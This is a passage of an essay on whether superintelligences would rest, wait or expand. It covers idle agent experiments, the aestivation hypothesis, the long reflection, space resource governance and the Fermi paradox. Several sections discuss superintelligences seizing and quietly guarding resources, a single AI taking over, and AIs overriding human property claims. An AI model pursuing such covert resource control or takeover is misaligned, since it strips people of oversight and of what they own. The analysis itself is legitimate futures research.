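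An agent may also be idle because someone told it to be. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of long-running agents, describes the default instructions of OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. These instructions told the agent that it had no independent goals, should not seek resources or power, and should normally stay silent when it had nothing to do. The behavior of an agent that followed them would reveal very little about what it would do without them.

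The closest thing to leisure appears in *Is this machine playing?* by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), who left thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed hills, invented sports and laid out pictures with the cubes. Some occasionally rested, replying with a single dot each time an automatic prompt told them to continue. The play also taught them useful skills. When the researchers later asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, those with thirty hours of experience averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

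One agent discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes, and noted that this gave it an unlimited supply. It used 31 cubes to spell its name. Later it spent about fifteen hours making a different pattern each hour, including stars and constellations, using only the original twelve cubes. An agent that wanted as many cubes as possible might have covered the island with them, but it would have gained little, because the island reset every hour. The real agent's instructions had also described it as curious and easily bored.

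## Waiting on purpose in order to use resources better

A superintelligence that rests or plays gives up some of what it could have had, because it prefers rest or play. It could also leave matter unused because it expects to get more out of that matter later, as a farmer leaves wheat standing until it ripens. From outside, resting and waiting might look the same for a very long time. But a superintelligence waiting for a gain will start using the matter once waiting no longer brings one, and until then it has good reason to keep everyone else away from it.

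Waiting can help if the same resources would achieve more later, or if the superintelligence learns in the meantime how best to use them.

### Computing in a colder universe

Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. It equals

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, so the memory loses disorder, or entropy. The total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and warm surroundings need more heat to gain the same amount. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, one joule can erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it can erase a hundred times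 as many.

A computer can avoid most erasure by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. This is called reversible computing, and in principle it needs very little energy. But every computer makes errors, and it has to erase the record of each error it corrects, so even an ideal machine eventually runs out of energy.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, concluded that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources and then sleep until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and proposed it to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. As space expands, the background radiation will cool to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule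 could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass to energy at that time would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now. The civilisation would have a reason to wake once the temperature reached its minimum. If the cooling never ended, it could always compute more by waiting longer, so it would never use its resources.

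The full gain is hardly practical. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. The universe will get that cold in about 270 billion years, and a joule can then erase about 300 million times as many bits as at 3 kelvin.

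Even this smaller gain would be worth having, but it comes very slowly, because in the long run the background temperature halves only about every twelve billion years. A superintelligence that waited a million years would get less than 0.01 percent more computation from each joule. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it no reason to pause for a century or a thousand years, since it would have to wait billions of years to gain much.

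It would also lose some of its resources during the wait. A typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a mind that could convert any matter completely into energy would lose little by letting the stars shine. But stars like the Sun would burn out long before the universe got cold enough, so a mind that depended on fusion would have to put them out before it started waiting.

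### Why the cold may not matter yet

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that almost none of this waiting is necessary. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had helped develop the theory of reversible computing. The argument starts from negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature outside.

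The original argument depends on temperature because it assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. If that is so, waiting until the radiation is colder does help. Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which this happens, but it needs a strange energy store that can supply a great deal of work without being able to absorb appreciable entropy.

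Ordinary matter can absorb a lot of entropy. A mind with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy from those bits into the cold object. It can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. In the ideal case no heat escapes into space, so the temperature of space makes no difference. All of the energy remains, and the mind can use it again when the universe is colder.

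A household might face a similar choice if the charge for collecting rubbish fell every year. With enough empty rooms, it could keep producing rubbish, store it indoors and pay for collection decades later. It would need to cut back only when the rooms were full. The present universe is full of hot stars and cold planets, so a superintelligence would have an enormous amount of room to store its waste entropy.

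Waiting starts to help once all the matter within reach is at one temperature. The only temperature difference left is then between that matter and the background radiation. If r is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background, the number of bits a mind can erase is proportional to r − 1 − ln r. For matter at 300 kelvin and a background at 3 kelvin, this expression equals 94. If the mind waits about 80 billion years, until the background is at 0.03 kelvin, the expression equals 9,990, which is 106 times as much. A mind that doesn't wait cools its matter to 3 kelvin straight away and gets almost nothing from the slow cooling that follows.

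Even at that stage, a civilisation could put off the wait by trapping some of the radiation in insulated containers and using it to absorb more entropy. It could keep doing this until it ran out of matter for containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to sleep until it controls all the matter it can reach and has fully exploited it. Before then, the cooling gives it an extra reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter can be made into containers.

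This answer is convincing if a mind has nearly perfect engines and insulation, but one with worse equipment would lose heat to space and might gain something by waiting. Bennett and colleagues also treat the background radiation as a simple store of heat with a falling temperature, and they aren't sure that the final wait would still be worthwhile in a more realistic model of the universe.

Mainly two parts of the hypothesis survive: a superintelligence might sleep after eons of activity, and it has a reason to think slowly. A computer running at a finite speed has something like friction, which produces less entropy per operation when each operation takes longer. A mind that was short of negentropy but had plenty of hardware would therefore slow down, at least until the errors that build up over time outweighed the saving. It would also want to stop stars from radiating their light into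 empty space, where nobody can recover it, and would have to start that work early.

### Option value and the long reflection

Option value is what an agent gains by delaying a choice it can't undo. Suppose a superintelligence could turn a planet into either of two things and doesn't know which is better. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If it chooses now, it can expect 50. If a century of study would tell it which is better, it can expect 100 by waiting, minus whatever it loses through the delay.

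Now suppose the mind could correct a mistake later, with a loss of 10 in value. Choosing now is then worth 95 on average, so waiting a century gains at most 5 and gives up a hundred years' use of the planet. Waiting to preserve option value therefore makes sense only if mistakes are hard to correct and the mind can expect to learn something while it waits. If it needs more computers to find the answer, it may have to build them on one planet before deciding what to do with the others.

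Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which people would first make themselves safe from extinction and then work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. Bostrom estimates that even a very long delay would be worth accepting for a small reduction in the risk of losing everything, though perhaps not for people who died before the benefits arrived.

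The reflection might not take long if very fast minds did the thinking. But if its purpose is for people to debate the question and change their minds, it can't go faster than they do, and it could easily take generations.

A more serious objection is that a long reflection may not be stable. Everyone has to hold back for the whole period, while a single group with one self-replicating probe could end it. Scott Alexander discusses a similar problem with a negotiated pause in AI development in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He expects such agreements to fall apart after a while, as arms control treaties have. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One side might also train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and better technology would make cheating easier every year. Meanwhile the world would remain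 exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that a pause should last decades, not centuries.

His reasons mostly concern a world in which people still control the weapons. He would accept a much longer wait once trustworthy AIs controlled them. A long reflection also looks more feasible then, but people would have made one of their most important decisions, which AIs to trust, before it began.

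A government strong enough to enforce the reflection might also refuse to end it, or might impose its own answer. MacAskill takes account of this danger in Forethought's more recent *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where he recommends that new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period unless renewed. His precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members brought permanent ones into force nine years later.

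MacAskill suggests that such a period might last twenty calendar years or end after a certain amount of computation. The choice could matter a great deal, because a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human would experience twenty years in ten and a half minutes, which would leave people no time to vote on a renewal.

### The case of the Sun

The essay *On Eating the Sun* predicts that someone or something will probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, other machines and fuel within the next 10,000 years. This prediction is a good test of the case for waiting because it applies even if a single patient agent is in charge.

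The Sun contains almost all of the mass within four light years. The essay cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Because reversible computing uses energy slowly, a superintelligence would want the Sun mostly as building material. The essay also argues that people rarely lose useful technologies and that each one makes others easier to invent, so progress will become very fast. Research at that stage would need a lot of computing. Computers made from the Earth would probably be enough to work out how to take the Sun apart, and the Sun would then provide the material for the remaining computers.

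If many agents compete, each has a strong reason to hurry, because having more machines and better technology gives it an advantage over the others. If the agents coordinate, they can act as a singleton, a single agent with no serious rival. According to the essay, a singleton might be reluctant to do anything hard to reverse, but it would probably still consume the Sun, because it could later convert the resulting machines into different ones.

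In terms of option value, this is the planet where a mistake is easy to correct. The argument is fair if the singleton is choosing between kinds of machine, but it fails if the singleton thinks it might come to value the Sun as a star, because turning machines back into a star would be much harder than turning them into other machines.

Reversibility also gives the singleton no reason to hurry. The Sun radiates less than a billionth of its mass in 10,000 years, so a singleton that wanted the mass would lose almost nothing by waiting that long. It would have a reason to hurry only if it needed to compute something soon. The essay mentions research and the general benefits of faster progress, but the singleton could still wait to use the Sun if the remaining problems could wait or if a computer the size of the Earth could solve them.

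The essay calls 10,000 years a conservative estimate, but it doesn't calculate how long the work would take. Lifting away half of the Sun's mass would take roughly 10⁴¹ joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives out in ten million years. To finish in 10,000 years, machines would have to release energy about a thousand times as fast as the Sun does and get rid of the waste heat. Fusing a small part of the Sun's hydrogen would supply the energy, so the deadline isn't impossible, but meeting it would be far harder than surrounding the Sun with collectors. Competitors who wanted an advantage within decades would fight over the Sun's light before its mass.

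### Who should decide

Competition is the main reason several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to settle the rules early. Forethought points out that a country or company that captured most of the Sun's energy could outgrow all others without attacking anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an early leader might build solar farms in space while the law was still unclear and then be very hard to dislodge. It recommends starting work now on a legal framework for property claims.

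Existing law offers little guidance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to explore and use space in the interests of all, but as The Space Review explains, countries disagree about what this means. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have their own laws on space mining. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the institutions set up during the Cold War to govern space no longer work.

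MacAskill would like to delay all large-scale space mining and settlement. He suggests that countries could ban certain uses of space resources or require international approval for them. The rules might take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy becomes 1 percent as large as Earth's. Countries might accept such rules now because they consider rapid expansion into space so unlikely, though for the same reason they may not bother to discuss them.

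Other proposals divide up the resources in advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and a supplement discusses how people might divide space afterwards. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical response, people would receive claims they could sell. One option in the supplement is to hand out 10 percent of resources at first, 10 percent more after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium.

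The critic fears that those who were rich when AI arrived would buy up everyone else's galaxies. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. The critic suggests making claims to galaxies impossible to sell, or assigning only the resources within 1,000 light years now and deciding later about each more distant shell of space.

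People could postpone deciding how to use distant resources without reaching them any later. A probe that travels at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away, while a radio message takes 1,000. People could launch the probe, spend the next 1,000 years debating what it should build, and still get their decision to the star by the time the probe arrives. This preserves most of the value of keeping their options open, provided that the probe follows the instructions it receives.

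Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence designed to enforce a short list of rules. This "nightwatchman" would stop settlers from seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. It would have to be near the settlers, because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought suggests that people might delay launching the probes until they had thought carefully about the rules, and that the nightwatchmen could accept updates from legitimate authorities afterwards.

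Forethought acknowledges that bad rules could remain in force everywhere for as long as the nightwatchmen last if they are hard to change. A fault shared by all the nightwatchmen would also affect every settlement. Making the nightwatchmen easier to update reduces the risk of being stuck with bad rules, but gives a hostile group more opportunity to change them. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

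Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), doubts that any human property claim would survive the arrival of superintelligence. He argues that property depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and a superintelligence would have more power than any court. A commenter replied that an AI which reliably followed its makers' instructions might keep existing institutions and money going. Lermen's objection is decisive if the AI doesn't care what people want. If it does care, property claims could matter a great deal, but only because the AI chose to honour them.

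### Control before use

Most of these plans put someone in control of matter long before anyone uses it. Sandberg and colleagues' sleepers have to spread out first, while other galaxies are still within reach, and leave machines to protect the supplies from rivals and from any of their own members who wake early. A nightwatchman can likewise hold a star system for people who haven't decided what to do with it. The long reflection and MacAskill's restrictions would instead keep the probes at home. But someone would still need the power to stop every launch, and whoever had it would already control access to everything beyond the Earth.

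A superintelligence could therefore take control of resources quickly even if it planned to build with them much later. The machines guarding those resources might be very hard to notice, since Sandberg and colleagues expect that a small number of machines with spare copies could last for immense periods. A superintelligence might own a star system for a billion years with no sign of its ownership except a few machines on an asteroid.

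## Many superintelligences, and what the sky shows

A superintelligence that rests, waits or wants little leaves matter for others to take. If many superintelligences exist, a few that expand could have more effect than all those that hold back. Hanson raised this as one of his main objections in 1996, when Clemmensen suggested that a fast mind might never leave its own star system because any benefit would come too late.

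### One conclusion or many

Clemmensen replied that each star system might produce only one superintelligence and that they might all reach the same "super-logical conclusion" that star travel is uneconomical.

Hanson answered that minds would probably have different motives, at least across the whole visible universe, unless some process pushed them towards conformity. He accepted that an unknown process might do this, but said that this possibility did not make Clemmensen's conclusion plausible.

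Suppose 10,000 superintelligences have arisen in our galaxy, and each has a 99 percent chance of staying at home. If they decide independently, about 100 will leave, and a single one could settle the galaxy by copying itself. For an even chance that none leaves, each would need about a 99.993 percent chance of staying at home.

The numbers are very different if the decisions aren't independent. Mathematicians on different planets would presumably find the same proofs. If there is a 10 percent chance that every superintelligence finds a convincing argument against star travel, there is at least a 10 percent chance that they all stay at home, however many there are. This is the strongest argument for Clemmensen's view. But an argument about what is worth doing has to start from what a mind wants, so minds with different goals could reason perfectly and still disagree.

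Seven years later, Bradbury proposed that advanced life naturally comes to prefer being invisible and not spreading. Hanson thought Bradbury had projected his own desires onto everyone else. He argued that, without unified control over the universe, evolution would eventually favour whoever left the most descendants. Control over a smaller region might be enough to prevent this there for a long time, though, if nobody outside could reach it.

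### Whether the first superintelligence would be alone

Anders Sandberg expected a succession of better and better minds, with human-level ones before superhuman ones. He questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would appear from nowhere, like a workstation at MIT that transcends overnight and takes over the world. If minds improved in succession, the first superintelligence would have to deal with many minds of human size and trillions of much smaller ones, and people would already have learned about some of the dangers.

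Clemmensen thought it more likely that the first superintelligence would be an experimenter combined with a workstation and a lot of software, and that it would quickly improve itself. Hanson replied that people, companies and nations can also change themselves quickly, but that useful change is much harder. He saw no reason this system would be an exception.

Whether one superintelligence ends up in control depends partly on how fast ability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and the two may remain rivals. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. So a succession of minds can still end with one in control if the last part of the growth is fast enough.

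In late 1998 Bostrom described this as a difference in outlook, saying that Sandberg and Hanson expected checks and balances to let many strategies coexist, while Yudkowsky, and to some extent Bostrom himself, thought the world might be brittle and end up in a simple state. Yudkowsky replied that people overestimate how common balance is because life can evolve only in the rare places where forces balance. This is a fair reason not to assume that rivals will stay evenly matched, but it doesn't show that one of them will win.

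### A singleton can pause

A singleton loses very little by waiting. But suppose two equal rivals share a solar system, and each can double its machines every year. If one pauses for ten years to think, the other becomes about a thousand times larger. Even a patient mind that wanted to leave the planets alone might have to start building to protect them.

Rivals could agree to wait, but each would need to know that the others were keeping the agreement. Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but larger groups mostly compete.

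Distance makes coordination harder. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the speed of light is a problem for the "zoo hypothesis", in which alien civilisations agree to avoid contact with us. Members on opposite sides of the galaxy would wait up to 200,000 years for a reply.

A mind can also be a singleton in its own solar system without being one in the galaxy. If it paused for a million years, a neighbour could take everything within nearly a million light years. It might therefore send out probes to claim territory before pausing.

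### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how rivals might behave if nobody could restrain them. He imagined colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, where the seeds grow into colonies that launch more seeds. He assumed that the first seed to arrive keeps the oasis, because property rights would be hard to enforce against something travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. To keep the mathematics manageable, he mostly treated oases as identical and technology as fixed.

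A colony that waits longer gathers more resources and can launch more seeds. If it launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey, it founds an average of

G = N/A

new colonies, as long as the oases are still empty. At the leading edge, G should equal 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch slightly earlier, still replace themselves and get ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would then form the new leading edge. Competition therefore selects for colonists who travel as fast as they can while leaving just one surviving successor each.

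For example, suppose oases are ten light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light. Colonists who stay for 50 years before launching advance ten light years every 70 years. Colonists who stay for 1,000 years to build a civilisation take 1,020 years to go as far. The first group reaches stars 1,000 light years away after 7,000 years, and the second after 102,000. By the time the second group arrives, the first has taken nearly all the stars on the way.

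They would also invest heavily in seeds that can survive the trip. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary seeds at the leading edge are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far through dust and radiation.

This kind of competition speeds up expansion, but the colonists may never use much of what they reach. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Colonists at the edge would take whatever supported rapid growth, and those left behind would hurry to catch up. Taking a large star apart, or even collecting most of its light, might take too long to be worthwhile.

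Hanson also found that, in two versions of the model, colonists should not launch seeds until growth at home has slowed. If colonists from here wanted their descendants to stay competitive, they would first use up our solar system's opportunities for rapid growth.

The largest gap in Hanson's argument, which he acknowledged, is that slower colonists with different values might follow the first wave and use what it left. He calculated that if a second wave from the same origin travelled at less than 79 percent of the speed of the first, it would have reached less than half the volume. Slow, thorough builders could still have an enormous region to work in. Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long.

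The model also needs many generations of colonists, because selection works slowly. *Space races* notes that long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, for example, needs only two or three generations. Colonists with other goals could imitate the racers during the launch and use most of their resources for something else.

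### The Fermi question

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has billions of stars, so even a small chance of intelligent life around each one would seem to imply many civilisations. By most estimates, one of them would need around ten million years to settle the galaxy, which is about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Some answers to Fermi's question involve restraint. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. But they could spread across the galaxy without it, because a frontier advancing at only a thousandth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about a hundred million years. The suggestion works only if almost every civilisation stops expanding altogether or grows far more slowly than this.

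Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that we may be alone, and that this shouldn't surprise us. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. This hides how uncertain the result is.

The paper gives a toy example with nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one civilisation for every billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But picking each factor at random from its range, and repeating the calculation many times, gives an empty galaxy in 21 percent of cases, because a few low factors are enough to make life extremely rare.

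What we know is much less certain than this, especially about how often life begins. Using rough ranges for the factors, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering that we see no sign of other civilizations. Including that evidence raises the chances to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The highest figures come from taking into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

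These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, but the main point is sound. If there is a good chance that thousands of civilisations never existed, nobody has to explain why they all stayed quiet.

### Loud aliens

Hanson later proposed that expanding civilisations exist but are too far away for us to see yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines "loud" aliens as ones that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. Its model has three parameters: how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how strongly their chance of appearing rises with time.

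The third parameter comes from the idea that evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them all.

On planets that complete all the hard steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion are left. If there were e steps on Earth, the average gap would be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, so the 1.1 billion years left suggest about four steps. Life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. After considering several corrections, Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle estimate for their model.

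Small stars can last for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear long after today, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. One proposed explanation is that "loud" aliens, which expand to fill the universe, prevent newcomers from arising in their territory. Any civilization that finds itself in an empty region must therefore have appeared early, before loud aliens arrived.

We don't see the aliens because they expand almost as fast as their light. If a civilisation started 100 million light years away and spread at 90 percent of the speed of light, we would meet it only about 11 million years after first seeing it, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, the gap would be 100 million years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million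 to two billion years.

The model also limits how common restraint can be. Suppose loud civilisations develop from quiet ones that typically last a million years. For us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become loud. For the galaxy to contain many restrained superintelligences, that fraction would have to be even smaller.

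These estimates assume that intelligent life requires hard steps and that planets around long-lived stars are habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the first assumption. It proposes that the way life and Earth's surface changed together may have made the evolution of something like humans more predictable. It doesn't claim to disprove the hard steps, but if there were few or none, humanity would look much less early and there would be less need for a deadline.

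### Looking for waste heat

A Dyson swarm at about room temperature would dim its star in visible light and give off its waste heat as a mid-infrared glow. Astronomers can look for this glow even if the builders have no interest in contacting anyone.

The largest early search used WISE, a NASA telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 that were bright enough in the mid-infrared that a civilisation could be turning more than half. Dust heated by young stars produces a similar glow and probably explains most of these.

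Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked for much smaller amounts of waste heat in 129 galaxies. They modelled the light from each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. When they added simulated swarms to the data, they could detect one that absorbed as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies where few new stars are forming. None of the real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight.

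*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers many more galaxies, about 20,000. Curtis and colleagues point out that its method can set an upper limit on waste heat but can't identify a candidate, because it doesn't separate waste heat from the light of stars and dust.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for partly finished swarms around single stars. They started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. About 320,000 had usable measurements at the two longest WISE wavelengths. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars with swarms, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted a model well. After removing stars in dusty clouds, weak signals and blended images, they had seven candidates, all small, cool stars called M dwarfs.

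Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars were ordinary, with no sign of youth that might explain a thick disc of dust. But WISE images are blurry enough to merge a star with a galaxy behind it, and astronomers later found evidence of this for six of the seven.

| Candidate | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source nearby (suggestive) |
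| B | A radio source and an offset in the infrared position |
| C | A companion 3.5 arcseconds away in near-infrared images |
| D | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | None so far |
| G | An active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

The evidence on candidate G comes from *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025). *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) uses older surveys to examine A, B and C. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) uses James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E to show that their extra infrared light came from galaxies behind them. The older surveys had shown no obvious problem with D or E, so the fact that no problem has been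 found with F so far means little.

The 2024 team had expected such coincidences to affect only a few candidates. They calculated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind a star, but applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. As Zackrisson and colleagues explain, a background galaxy may be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences, although other checks would remove many of them.

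Partial swarms could show whether builders stop partway. Suppose builders had put swarms around 100,000 stars in our galaxy over the last billion years, and each swarm took 31 years to build, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. The chance that even one would be under construction today is about 0.3 percent. If astronomers found several partial swarms, their builders would probably have either stopped early or worked very slowly.

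### Restraint or rarity

The lack of any visible sign of other civilisations is evidence against a universe full of civilisations that expand early and visibly. But we can't tell from it whether civilisations are rare or restrained, because the sky would look the same either way.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that civilisations are extremely rare, a 10 percent chance that they are common but all restrained, and a 40 percent chance that they are common and some expand. If the empty sky rules out the last possibility, the first two rise to about 83 and 17 percent, so rarity remains five times as likely as restraint.

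Choosing between rarity and universal restraint requires a separate reason. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord favour rarity because scientists know so little about how life begins, and because universal restraint would require extremely reliable motives. But they also assume that at least 1 percent of intelligent civilisations become detectable, and they acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. Someone who took Clemmensen's shared conclusion seriously would consider the fraction radically uncertain, and would therefore find the empty sky weaker evidence that life is rare.

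Expansion might also be hard to see. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so a civilisation could enclose many dim ones without changing the galaxy's total light much. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. The wildfire-like expansion Hanson describes could have passed through our region long ago, and the dormant civilisations of the aestivation hypothesis would leave most stars shining until the universe was colder.

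Closer searches could help distinguish between some of these explanations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a suggestion by Davies and Wagner that scientists search images of the Moon for alien artefacts. An old machine there would show that someone had reached the solar system and left most of it alone. Signs of many technological civilisations that had stayed around their own stars would be better evidence of restraint. Repeated failures to find even simple life on suitable planets would support the idea that life is rare.
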